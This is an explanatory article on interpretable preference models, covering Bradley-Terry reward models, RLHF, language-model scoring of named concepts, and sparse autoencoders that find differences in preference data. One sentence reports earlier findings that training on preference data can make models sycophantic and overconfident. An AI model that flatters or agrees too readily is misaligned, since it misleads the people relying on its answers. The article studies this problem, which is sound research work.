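# Interpretable preference models: reading what people value from pairwise choices between texts

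## Pairwise choices, reward models and preference profiles

An interpretable preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two texts a person will choose, using properties with plain names, such as warmth, hedging or the use of bullet points. The model gives each property a weight, and researchers read the weights as a rough profile of what a person or group values in a text. Most of this work concerns chatbot answers, because AI companies collect large numbers of people's choices between such answers and use them to train the language models behind chatbots.

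Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, illustrated the problem with the question "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" Answer A begins "Yes, meat in a split roll is a sandwich". Answer B consists of two emojis, a hot dog and a thinking face, and the words "Depends on individual beliefs." Someone who picks B may like emojis or answers that leave room for more than one view, or they may have found A bossy, or been in a hurry and picked B because it was short. We cannot tell from a single choice which explanation is right. Over thousands of choices, though, the same differences appear in other combinations, such as emojis attached to a firm answer, so we can estimate how much each one affects what people choose.

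### Preference data

The hot dog question, its two answers and a record of which one was chosen make up a preference pair, and a collection of such pairs is preference data. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other.

The best-known early use of such data in a general-purpose assistant is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

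1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point.

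This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Only about 40 contractors supplied the data. OpenAI chose them with a screening test and gave them detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the stated preferences of these contractors and of the researchers, not broader human values. The contractors' preferences also differed, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

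Paid workforces still produce much of the preference data for the leading models, according to Lambert, who puts a small contract at around $500,000. Companies also gather choices from ordinary users, for instance when ChatGPT shows two answers side by side. Some developers have another language model judge instead. Some interfaces allow a tie, while Anthropic's early one used an eight-point scale with no middle, so people had to favor one answer. Developers usually reduce each judgment to a single bit, chosen or rejected, before training.

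Six public datasets come up repeatedly in the research on interpretable preference models. Movva and colleagues analysed all of them:

- HH-RLHF (the first two letters stand for "helpful" and "harmless") comes from Anthropic, whose labelers talked with an early assistant and chose between two possible replies.
- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now simply Arena, is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models.
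- PRISM contains conversations about values and contested subjects such as abortion and religion, in which participants ranked answers drawn from 21 different models.
- Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instruction as PRISM, but a single model wrote all four candidate answers, under orders to express "diverse values". It also has annotator identifiers, so researchers can follow one person across many choices.
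- Stanford Human Preferences consists largely of Reddit comments, with upvotes standing in for a labeler's choice. Movva and colleagues kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser.
- PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, centres on the safety of answers. Movva and colleagues used a version that merges several attributes into one overall choice.

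### The Bradley-Terry model

People disagree, and the same person may choose differently tomorrow, so a model of choices has to predict probabilities. Nearly all reward models use the probability model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, starts with its original form, in which each item has a hidden positive strength. An item's probability of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/(3+1), or 75%.

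Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, since its outputs can be any number. The usual remedy is to write each strength as *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of a score, which may be negative. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two texts, a little algebra gives

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The function on the right, 1/(1 + e^−t), is the logistic function. It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Large positive numbers give probabilities close to 1, large negative numbers give probabilities close to 0, and zero gives exactly one half.

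The same relation is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of A are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 1.10. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A equal the score difference s(A) − s(B).

| Score difference (log-odds) | Odds of A | Chance that A is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
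| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |

Equal increases in the score difference between two texts change the predicted probability by different amounts. An increase from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, and one from 1 to 2 adds only 15. The predictions depend only on this difference, so adding 10 to every text's score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the other text's score.

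The model makes a fairly strong assumption about people. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two and win 88% of the time. Real choices can violate this. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, notes that preferences shift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. No assignment of scores can reproduce a circle. Lambert considers Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

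A second difficulty, raised in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), is that the model was originally used to match players in games, and it is not obvious why it should carry over to texts, which people compare only sparsely. A chess player's score can be estimated from a long record of games, but a chatbot's answer may appear in only one comparison. So rather than a separately fitted score for each text, one needs a rule that computes a score from the text itself, which also works for texts that nobody has compared.

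### How an opaque reward model learns the score

In an opaque reward model, this rule is a neural network. Engineers usually start from an existing language model, which turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The embeddings Movva and colleagues used have 1,536 numbers each. Engineers then add a final layer that multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results into a score.

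In a made-up example, each answer has an embedding of three numbers. Answer A's is (0.5, 0.2, −0.1), answer B's is (0.3, −0.1, 0.1), and the weights in the final layer are 1, 2 and −1. Then A scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0, and B scores 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A.

At first these predictions are poor. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a pair:

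loss = −log P(chosen text beats rejected text)

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen text two points above the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen text two points below. An algorithm adjusts the final weights, and usually the language model underneath them as well, to lower the average loss. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters this way. They found that they had to process all the pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, each answer came up several times in different comparisons and the network overfitted, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones.

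The output is one number per text. If the firm answer about hot dogs scores 1.0 and the one with emojis scores 0, an engineer can tell which answer the model predicts people will choose and how confident the prediction is, but not why the firm answer scored higher. Inspecting the model doesn't help much. The final layer is a weighted sum, and anyone can print the weights, but the embedding entries they multiply have no labels. In the example above, we can see that the second entry counts double, but not what that means about people.

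Lambert lists some of the factors that the single number combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Developers then strongly optimize a language model for this mixture. Movva and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on preference data can make models sycophantic (too ready to flatter or agree) and overconfident. They argue that developers could prevent more of these side effects if they understood what their data encoded.

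### A score made of named concepts

An interpretable preference model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and replaces the nameless numbers with concepts, which are properties that one can name in plain words. Each text gets a concept score for each concept. The overall score is a weighted sum of these, so the log-odds of choosing A are a weighted sum of the differences:

log-odds of A = w₁ × (difference in concept 1) + w₂ × (difference in concept 2) + …

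The list of differences between A and B is the difference vector. Each weight w is a coefficient, the amount the log-odds change when the difference in that concept grows by one unit and the other differences stay the same. The list of coefficients is the preference profile of the person, group or dataset that supplied the choices.

For the hot dog pair, suppose that we measure three concepts. Answer A has one unit less of emoji use than B, one unit less of considering both sides, and one unit more of concrete information, so the difference vector is (−1, −1, +1). The following coefficients are invented:

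| | Emojis | Both sides | Concrete information | Log-odds of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Second person | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 25% |

The two people like emojis equally, but they differ on the hot dog because the first cares mostly about concrete information and the second about balance. An opaque reward model trained on each person's choices might predict the same two percentages, but its output would not show why they differ. The coefficients also show trade-offs. For the first person, one unit of concrete information makes up for three units of missing emojis.

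This also helps with a problem separate from opacity. Two texts may differ in thousands of ways, and the data seldom settle which difference drove a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. We assume that the student wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model over embeddings treats every difference as an equally plausible cause. A short list of sensible concepts rules out most of the silly explanations in advance, but it can also rule out a true one if whoever drew up the list didn't think of it.

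### Origins in economics and market research

Economists worked out most of this for goods long before anyone applied it to texts. Kelvin Lancaster proposed in 1966 that people do not value goods as such. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976), a later reprint, assumes in its summary that goods have multiple characteristics in fixed proportions and that consumers have preferences over those characteristics. On this view, a shopper buys an orange for characteristics such as its sweetness and vitamins, and has to take them in the proportions the orange provides.

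Daniel McFadden provided the statistical counterpart in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, which circulated as a working paper, McFadden (1972), before appearing in print in 1974. In a conditional logit model, each option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes, and the probability of choosing an option is *e* raised to its value, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. With two options, this reduces to the logistic function of the difference between their values, exactly as in Bradley-Terry. Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, uses cost as an example of an attribute. In a study of commuters, the attributes might be fare and travel time, and the ratio of their weights then shows how much people will pay to save an hour.

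Market researchers developed a closely related method, conjoint analysis. They show respondents hypothetical products that vary in price, size, brand and other features, ask them to rank the products or choose among them, and estimate how much each feature adds to a product's appeal. Wierenga (1984), in *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model*, noted the direct link between Lancaster's view of goods as bundles of characteristics and the multi-attribute models of consumer research.

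A bus ride has a fare, and a researcher who invents a product for a conjoint study decides its features, but a chatbot's answer comes with no scores for how warm, specific or evasive it is. Scoring tens of thousands of answers by hand would be slow and expensive. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) instead asked a language model for the concept scores and fitted a logistic regression to the differences in scores between the two answers in each pair.

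## Scoring texts on named concepts with a language model

Go and colleagues wrote their list of 13 concepts by hand: helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factual accuracy, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, neglect of the user's context, and neglect of the user's individual preferences. They added answer length as a fourteenth concept, which a computer can count without any judgment.

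Go and colleagues use a shared template to write a question for each of the 13 concepts. For factual accuracy, they tell the language model that it will see a conversation between a human and an AI assistant and must judge whether the reply is factually correct. They give it a scale from 1 ("egregiously incorrect") to 10 ("fully correct"), then the conversation, and ask for only a number. For the other concepts, only the description and the labels at the two ends of the scale change. Each preference pair has two replies, so scoring it takes 26 questions. They use two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL, to score 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and another 20,000 from Stanford Human Preferences.

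Raw scores are hard to compare across concepts. A model may give nearly every answer an 8 or a 9 for relevance but spread its scores for detail from 2 to 9, so a one-point gap is more unusual for relevance. Go and colleagues rescaled each concept's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data, which makes one unit a typical distance from the average. They then subtracted one answer's rescaled scores from the other's. The table shows five of GPT-3.5's scores for two answers to the question "What things can I create with java programming?" One answer is a sentence describing Java as a language for creating computer applications, and the other is just "Robots".

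| Concept | Sentence about applications | "Robots" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.21 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Readability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.69 | −0.57 | 2.26 |
| Attention to context | 2.12 | −0.24 | 2.36 |

The last column is part of the pair's difference vector, and the logistic regression needs nothing else about the two texts.

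Anyone reading the results has to watch the direction of the scales. Five of the concepts are faults, and Go and colleagues scored them in reverse, so that 10 for "biased" means "not biased at all". A positive coefficient for "biased" therefore means that people favored *unbiased* answers. The exact wording of the questions seems to matter less. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased all the descriptions, the resulting preference model picked good answers about as often as before. (Another language model, Claude, preferred its picks to randomly selected answers 72% of the time, against 74% with the original wording, a difference within the margin of error.)

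### Letting a language model propose the concepts

Go and colleagues suggested that language models might discover the concepts as well as score them, and Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, built a procedure that does so. They used eight collections of preference pairs: five from Reddit (general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations), software questions from Stack Overflow, safety data from PKU, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 made the choices. Each had 800 pairs, half of them for discovery. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did most of the work:

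1. It labeled every question with a subject and a task, such as "advice". For each collection, the researchers then drew 300 batches of five pairs, many of them with a subject or task in common.
2. For each batch, it proposed ten concepts that might explain the choices and described each in a sentence. That makes up to 3,000 proposals per collection. Early trials kept producing the same general ideas, so the researchers set aside ten common concepts, such as helpfulness, and in half the batches asked for different ones.
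3. A program reduced the words in each name to their stems and flagged names with a stem in common, such as "relevance to user query" and "relevancy". Gemini decided whether the two meant the same thing, and the researchers kept the more frequent one. This left 624 concepts, 75 of which had come up in at least four of the eight collections.
4. Gemini wrote a definition for each concept, stating what a high score and a low score indicate.

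In a preliminary experiment, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a smaller Gemini model and got mostly the same concepts. They suspect that Gemini bases the concepts on the texts and makes little use of which one was chosen. If so, the list describes differences a language model finds between the texts, and evidence about what people want is used only in the regression.

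To build the difference vectors, Calderon and colleagues first had Gemini pick out the concepts relevant to a question, and set the difference to 0 for all the others. They then tried two schemes. In direct comparison, Gemini compares the two answers and gives +1 if the first fits the concept's definition better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they fit equally well. Because language models are sensitive to the order of the answers, Gemini compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers enter a 0 if the results conflict. In separate scoring, Gemini scores each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and the difference between the two scores goes into the vector.

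To check Gemini's judgments against people's, Calderon and colleagues had two doctoral students and four undergraduates each judge 40 pairs on ten concepts, for 400 judgments per person. Gemini's "advantage probability" was 0.85, meaning that 85% of its judgments were at least as close to the majority view as an individual annotator's.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because ties count in Gemini's favor and the annotators agreed only weakly with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.27 between pairs of annotators and was 0.33 between Gemini and the human majority. So Gemini is a fair substitute for one of these annotators, but a single annotator is not very reliable at judging which answer shows more of a concept. The annotators also only compared answers directly, so the scores from 1 to 7 remain unchecked.

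### From imagined reasons to directions in an embedding

The discovery procedure of Wojtowicz and colleagues uses no human choices at all. It starts from a collection of texts and has five stages, with the open model Qwen3-32B as proposer and judge:

1. **Sampling.** The researchers draw 100 pairs of texts from three bands of cosine distance, a measure of how far apart two embeddings are. The bands ensure that some pairs are similar and others very different.
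2. **Reasons.** For each pair, the language model imagines a large and diverse group of people and lists five reasons for choosing each text, 1,000 reasons in all. The instructions ask for general tastes ("Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension") and rule out verdicts on quality, such as better acting.
3. **Condensing.** The model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and turns these into 10 or 15 concepts, with a description of both ends of each. Conciseness, for example, runs from "Wordy" to "Concise", with a sketch of a person who might like each end.
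4. **Scoring.** For each concept, the model compares pairs of texts and decides which shows more of it, or that the difference is negligible. Each text takes part in about 30 comparisons, and the researchers discard verdicts that change when the order is swapped. They then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the wins and losses, which gives every text a score on that concept. Here the formula predicts which of two texts is, say, more formal, and not which one people prefer.
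5. **Fitting a direction.** Each text also has an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The researchers look for 4,096 weights whose weighted sum comes close to the text's score.

The fifth stage uses ridge regression. If s is a text's score on a concept, φ its embedding and v the list of weights, the procedure finds the v that minimizes

sum over all texts of (s − v·φ)² + α × (sum of the squared weights)

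The first term penalizes bad approximations and the second penalizes large weights, with α setting the balance. Without the second term, many different lists of weights would fit perfectly, because there are far more weights than texts. The result v is a direction in the embedding space, which lets researchers score new texts without prompting the language model again. They subtract one text's embedding from the other's and take the dot product of the result with each direction, which gives the difference vector.

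Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the procedure to moral dilemmas, movies, wines and chatbot answers, and calculated three figures for each. The first, coverage, is the share of the variation between the embeddings of randomly drawn texts that the concepts' directions capture. The second compares coverage with the most that any set of the same number of directions could capture. The third, independence, is 1 if a concept is uncorrelated with the others in its set, and approaches 0 if the others make it redundant.

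| Domain | Texts | Concepts | Coverage | Share of the possible maximum | Average independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 300 | 10 | 15.1% | 57.8% | 0.88 |
| Movies | 100 | 10 | 14.6% | 46.8% | 0.84 |
| Wines | 100 | 15 | 17.2% | 53.0% | 0.90 |
| Chatbot answers | 50 | 15 | 6.2% | 14.4% | 0.54 |

Chatbot answers come out worst on every measure. The best 15 directions would capture about 43% of the variation among them (coverage divided by the share of the maximum), so the named concepts miss a lot of structure. Some of what they miss may be harmless, because the calculation pairs answers at random. Two answers to different questions differ mainly in subject, whereas the answers in a preference pair share a prompt. The collection also had only fifty texts, which is few for fitting 4,096 weights and may explain why sustainability and historical context appear among the 15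 concepts for chatbot answers in general.

The low independence is harder to justify. Practicality scored only 0.38 because it overlaps with another concept, actionability. The high end of practicality is "Grounded in real-world application", and the high end of actionability offers "clear, practical steps". Wojtowicz and colleagues later tested their concepts for dilemmas and movies on about 900 people, but not their concepts for chatbot answers.

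### Measuring agreement one concept at a time

Researchers can also use these judgments without regression, by counting how often people chose the text that shows more of a single concept. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that Arduin Findeis and others published in 2025, works along these lines. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique, starts with written principles and uses feedback based on them to train a model. The inverse method starts with the feedback. It generates candidate principles from preference pairs, clusters similar ones, picks a sample and tests them against the data. It outputs a "constitution", a list of principles that together account for the choices.

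Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, turned this into a toolkit that tests each concept separately. Users can have it discover concepts or use a list that the researchers compiled from earlier studies and online discussions. For each pair, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the experiments) decides which answer is, for example, more confident, with "both" and "neither" as further options. The toolkit then calculates a measure called strength:

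strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picked one of the two answers. Kappa measures how well these picks match the human choices. Since the toolkit shuffles the answers, it sets chance agreement at one half, which makes kappa twice the agreement rate, minus 1. Suppose the model picks one answer as more confident in 400 of 1,000 pairs, and people chose that answer in 260 of them. Relevance is 0.4, agreement is 65% and kappa is 0.3, so the strength is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Subtracting the 140 disagreements from the 260 agreements and dividing by all 1,000 pairs gives the same number.

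An earlier paper, *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), used a similar measure, also based on agreements minus disagreements. But its analysis of choices between existing texts left out pairs in which both texts showed a concept equally. A concept that seldom distinguishes two texts can therefore score as high on that measure as one that distinguishes nearly all of them, whereas its strength would be lower.

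In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues found the highest strengths for more structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual accuracy (0.11), and the lowest for conciseness (−0.09). They also analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs. All three favored verbosity, the experts least (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples) and GPT-4 Turbo most (0.38). Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge, and to a lesser extent the non-experts, may follow simpler rules.

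The toolkit can also describe chatbots if, for each pair, we record which answer a given model wrote instead of which answer people chose. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena and released a different version to the public. Compared with the public version, the experimental one had a strength of 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone, so its answer was wordier and more enthusiastic in almost every pair.

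Measuring one concept at a time is simple, and adding a concept to the list leaves the results for the others unchanged. But a concept can score high only because it is correlated with another that people value. For example, someone might pick the longer answer nine times out of ten and ignore formatting completely. If the longer answer is also the more formatted one in 80% of pairs, this person will pick the more formatted answer about 74% of the time, giving formatting a strength of 0.48. A regression that includes both concepts would give formatting a coefficient near zero, because it can use the other 20% of pairs, where the longer answer is less formatted. We therefore can't tell from the Arena figures of 0.17 and 0.16 whether visitors like formatting, length or both. Findeis and colleagues caution that a high strength may belong to the concept itself or to a closely correlated one.

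### Comparing two texts or scoring each one

Most researchers who prefer direct comparison say it is easier. Findeis and colleagues point out that one can often tell which of two answers is friendlier without being able to put a consistent number on friendliness. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried both pairwise comparison and scores from 0 to 5, and found that pairwise comparison consistently gave better ratings. They warn that a model's use of a scale can drift from one text to the next. Coarse scales also lose information. If a model gives two answers an 8 for warmth, the difference between their scores is 0, even if one is plainly warmer when we read them side by side.

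But a direct comparison doesn't measure the size of a difference. A slightly warmer answer gets +1, and so does a much warmer one. The verdicts also can't be added together. If A beats B and B beats C, both differences are +1, so the difference between A and C should be 2, but the largest possible verdict is +1. So comparisons alone don't give any single text a score, which developers need when they want a preference model to rate a new answer. Scoring each text separately does, and it takes fewer judgments when a prompt has many answers. Nine answers require nine scores per concept, but 36 comparisons, or 72 if each pair is judged in both orders.

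Wojtowicz and colleagues get some of both advantages by comparing texts first and then calculating scores from the results. But their procedure took about four hours per domain on four high-end processors, even though the collections held at most 300 texts. Most of that time went to the comparisons.

The two schemes predict choices about equally well. Calderon and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to both and predicted 66.0% of human choices correctly with separate scores and 65.5% with direct comparisons. The differences were larger within individual collections. Separate scores did better on legal questions (71.2% against 62.3%) and food (68.1% against 61.2%), while direct comparisons did better on software (70.8% against 63.8%) and book and film recommendations (67.1% against 61.8%). There's no obvious reason for this pattern. Averaged over 12 sources of choices, most of them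 language models acting as judges, direct comparisons did slightly better, 78.4% to 77.0%. The researchers still used separate scores to interpret the coefficients, because direct comparisons have only three possible values and so give less detail.

### Where the scores go wrong

Some concepts are too vague to score. People can agree on which answer is longer, but "authority" and "depth of knowledge" can be read in many ways. Both were among the concepts with the most influence on human choices in the study by Calderon and colleagues, and the low agreement among the study's annotators suggests that vagueness is a common problem. A language model will still return a score, and it may interpret "authority" consistently, but a person who later sees the word in a preference profile may interpret it differently.

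Oh and colleagues made the scores less vague by counting where they could. A simple program measured a summary's length and the share of its words that do not occur in the source. For several other concepts, GPT-4o split the text into short factual statements and checked each one. The hallucination score, for example, was the share of statements that were incorrect according to the source. This method works for factual concepts but much less well for concepts such as warmth.

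Another weakness is that concepts can overlap. Go and colleagues had separate questions for "readability" and "easy-to-understand", and their readability question asks both whether a reply is easy to read and whether it is too technical. Automatically discovered concepts can overlap too. The merging step of Calderon and colleagues considers only names that share a word stem, so "helpfulness" and "usefulness" both remained, as did "accuracy" and "factuality". When two concepts nearly always rise and fall together, few pairs in the data can show which of them people care about.

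The most serious failure is when the scorer rates an answer's overall quality instead of the concept it was asked about. In one example from Go and colleagues, an answer wrongly credits the Mona Lisa to Gian Lorenzo Bernini in one short sentence. GPT-3.5 reasonably gave it −0.85 for factual accuracy, but also gave it −1.04 for readability, while a correct answer in two equally plain sentences got 0.88 for readability. Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations between their concepts, which they explained by saying that the questions address similar things. A scorer that confuses overall quality with the concept would produce the same pattern, and they did not test for it. If GPT-3.5 often made this mistake, the coefficient for readability partly reflects a preference for correct answers.

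## Learning the concepts from differences between texts

In the methods described so far, a researcher or a language model first describes the concepts, and a scorer then looks for them in the texts. Movva and colleagues instead search thousands of preference pairs for recurring differences between the texts, treat each difference as a concept, and only then ask a language model to name it.

The method first subtracts the embedding of answer B from that of answer A. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so much of what they share, such as the subject, cancels out. The result is a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects how the answers differ. Because people can't read these numbers directly, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites the list as a few active units out of a larger set.

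### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. The one that Movva and colleagues train has 32 units. For each pair, an encoder computes an activation for every unit, which is a weighted sum of the 1,536 entries in the embedding difference. A decoder then goes the other way. Each unit has a direction, a list of 1,536 numbers of its own, and the decoder multiplies each direction by the unit's activation z and adds up the results:

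rebuilt difference = z₁ × direction 1 + z₂ × direction 2 + … + z₃₂ × direction 32

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimize the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt difference is from the original.

With this objective alone, the units would rarely correspond to concepts such as emojis or hedging, because mixtures of the 32 directions, with the activations adjusted to match, could rebuild every difference equally well. So a sparsity rule also limits the network to about four active units per pair. The network then rebuilds the differences best if each direction captures a difference that often occurs without the others. The rule is based on the assumption that answers can differ in many ways but any two differ in only a few.

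The particular rule, BatchTopK, applies to a whole batch of pairs at once. If the batch has B pairs and the target is K active units per pair, the rule keeps the B × K largest activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero. Here is an invented batch of three pairs, with four units and a target of one:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | **0.9** | −0.1 | **0.7** | 0.2 |
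| Pair 2 | 0.1 | **−0.8** | 0.3 | 0 |
| Pair 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

The three activations in bold are the furthest from zero, so they stay and the other nine become 0. Pair 1 keeps two units, pair 2 keeps one, and pair 3 keeps none, perhaps because its answers are nearly the same. A rule that kept exactly one unit per pair would have dropped the 0.7 and kept the much weaker 0.4. After training, a fixed cutoff replaces the ranking, so a pair's activations no longer depend on which other pairs are in the batch.

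Most sparse autoencoders turn negative activations into zeros. Movva and colleagues keep them, because either answer can have more of a concept. A positive activation of the emoji unit means that A has more emojis, and a negative one means that B does. With the usual version, the network learned two units for the same concept, one for each answer. The researchers also require the first eight units to rebuild the differences without the other 24, which encourages a mix of broad and specific concepts.

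Thirty-two units is very few compared with the tens of thousands that an autoencoder for a language model's internal states may need. That autoencoder has to cover everything a text could be about, whereas two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways. Movva and colleagues tried up to 128 units and found that the extra ones didn't improve predictions of people's choices and more often repeated one another. But more units did show more detail. On Community Alignment, 32 units gave 24 distinct concepts and 128 units gave 72.

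### Naming the units

At this stage a unit is only a direction and a column of activations. To name it, Movva and colleagues draw five pairs from the top 5% of the unit's activations, show them to GPT-5, and ask what difference all five share. The name must be a concrete property that a single answer can have, which rules out "is helpful" and any name containing "more". GPT-5 has to describe answer A, so some names are negative. If every B discusses the environment and no A does, the name should be "does not discuss the environment".

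The researchers repeat this with different samples until they have five candidate names per unit, and then test each name on 300 other pairs in which the unit is active. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, decides whether the name fits A better (+1), B better (−1) or neither (0). The correlation between these verdicts and the unit's activations is the name's fidelity. The researchers keep the name with the highest fidelity, and drop the unit from the analysis if even that correlation could easily be due to chance. (They require p < 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter to allow for the number of units.)

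This test is fairly easy to pass, since with 300 pairs and 32 units a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity was 0.33 over seven datasets, the six described earlier and a training mixture called Tulu 3. At that correlation, the verdicts account for about 11% of the variation in a unit's activations. The figure is low partly because the judge's verdicts have only three values and some are surely wrong. Still, passing the test shows only that the name and the unit are related, not that the unit measures exactly what the name describes.

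Between 16 of the 32 units (on PKU-SafeRLHF) and 31 (on Community Alignment) ended up with a valid name.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The method distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a concept on which the two answers in a dataset's pairs differ. An expressed preference is a concept that also predicts which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the annotators' choices cannot show which values they prefer, even if they care a great deal about the difference. More data of the same kind would not help.

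Developers can find the measurable preferences from the texts alone, because the autoencoder and the naming step don't use people's choices. They can therefore run both steps before paying annotators, and generate different answers if a concept they want to ask about is missing. They then find the expressed preferences with a logistic regression of the choices on the activations.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instructions, but their measurable preferences are very different. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found mostly differences in style, tone and willingness to answer. One concept is "won't express personal opinions on controversial topics", which is active in 20% of pairs, and another is avoiding the phrase "As an AI". In Community Alignment, the differences are mostly about content and values, such as whether an answer emphasizes sustainability, luxury,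 or traditional choices that respect authority. (There are exceptions, and one unit distinguishes prose from lists.)

This is probably because PRISM's answers come from 21 models that differ in manner and in what they refuse, whereas Community Alignment's come from a single model prompted to vary the values. So the lack of a coefficient for sustainability in a PRISM profile doesn't show that its participants were indifferent to the environment, since they may never have been offered two answers that differed on it.

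A measurable concept with no detectable effect is more informative, because people could have favored it and apparently didn't. On Arena, only 7 of the 22 named concepts predicted people's choices, compared with 29 of 31 on Community Alignment. Some of this gap may come from sample size, since Community Alignment is the largest of the datasets and smaller effects are easier to detect with more data.

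### Testing the concepts against people's reasons

Some annotators for Community Alignment explained why they preferred an answer. Movva and colleagues did not use these explanations in any step of their method, so they could check the concepts against them. For 5,000 pairs, they used GPT-5 to judge whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four concepts active for that pair. The explanation did in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random concepts that were not active.

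In one match, an annotator chose a bike tour because "the list format helps me better read" the route, and the most active unit was the one for lists. In one failure, an annotator chose a plot outline for a 20-minute film because it was "the most structured", but the most active unit was about time management, presumably because the outline gave the length of each part in minutes.

A third of the explanations (33.3%) matched concepts on which the two answers hardly differed, so loose matching probably accounts for some of the 60.4% too. The matching also ignored direction, so an annotator's praise for a discussion of AI would have counted as a match for "does not discuss AI". The 27-point gap does show that the autoencoder often picks up differences that people notice and think worth mentioning. It can't show that those differences decided the choice, partly because people are poor at describing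 their own reasons.

For a second check, Movva and colleagues took the ten concepts with the strongest effects in each of five datasets and kept the 47 that still predicted choices when they were all in one regression. Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated the names. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable, meaning that a reader could easily decide whether an answer had the property, and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The team calls this a basic "sniff test", which seems right, since the raters judged whether the names were clear and worth exploring, and the concepts were the strongest ones rather than a random selection.

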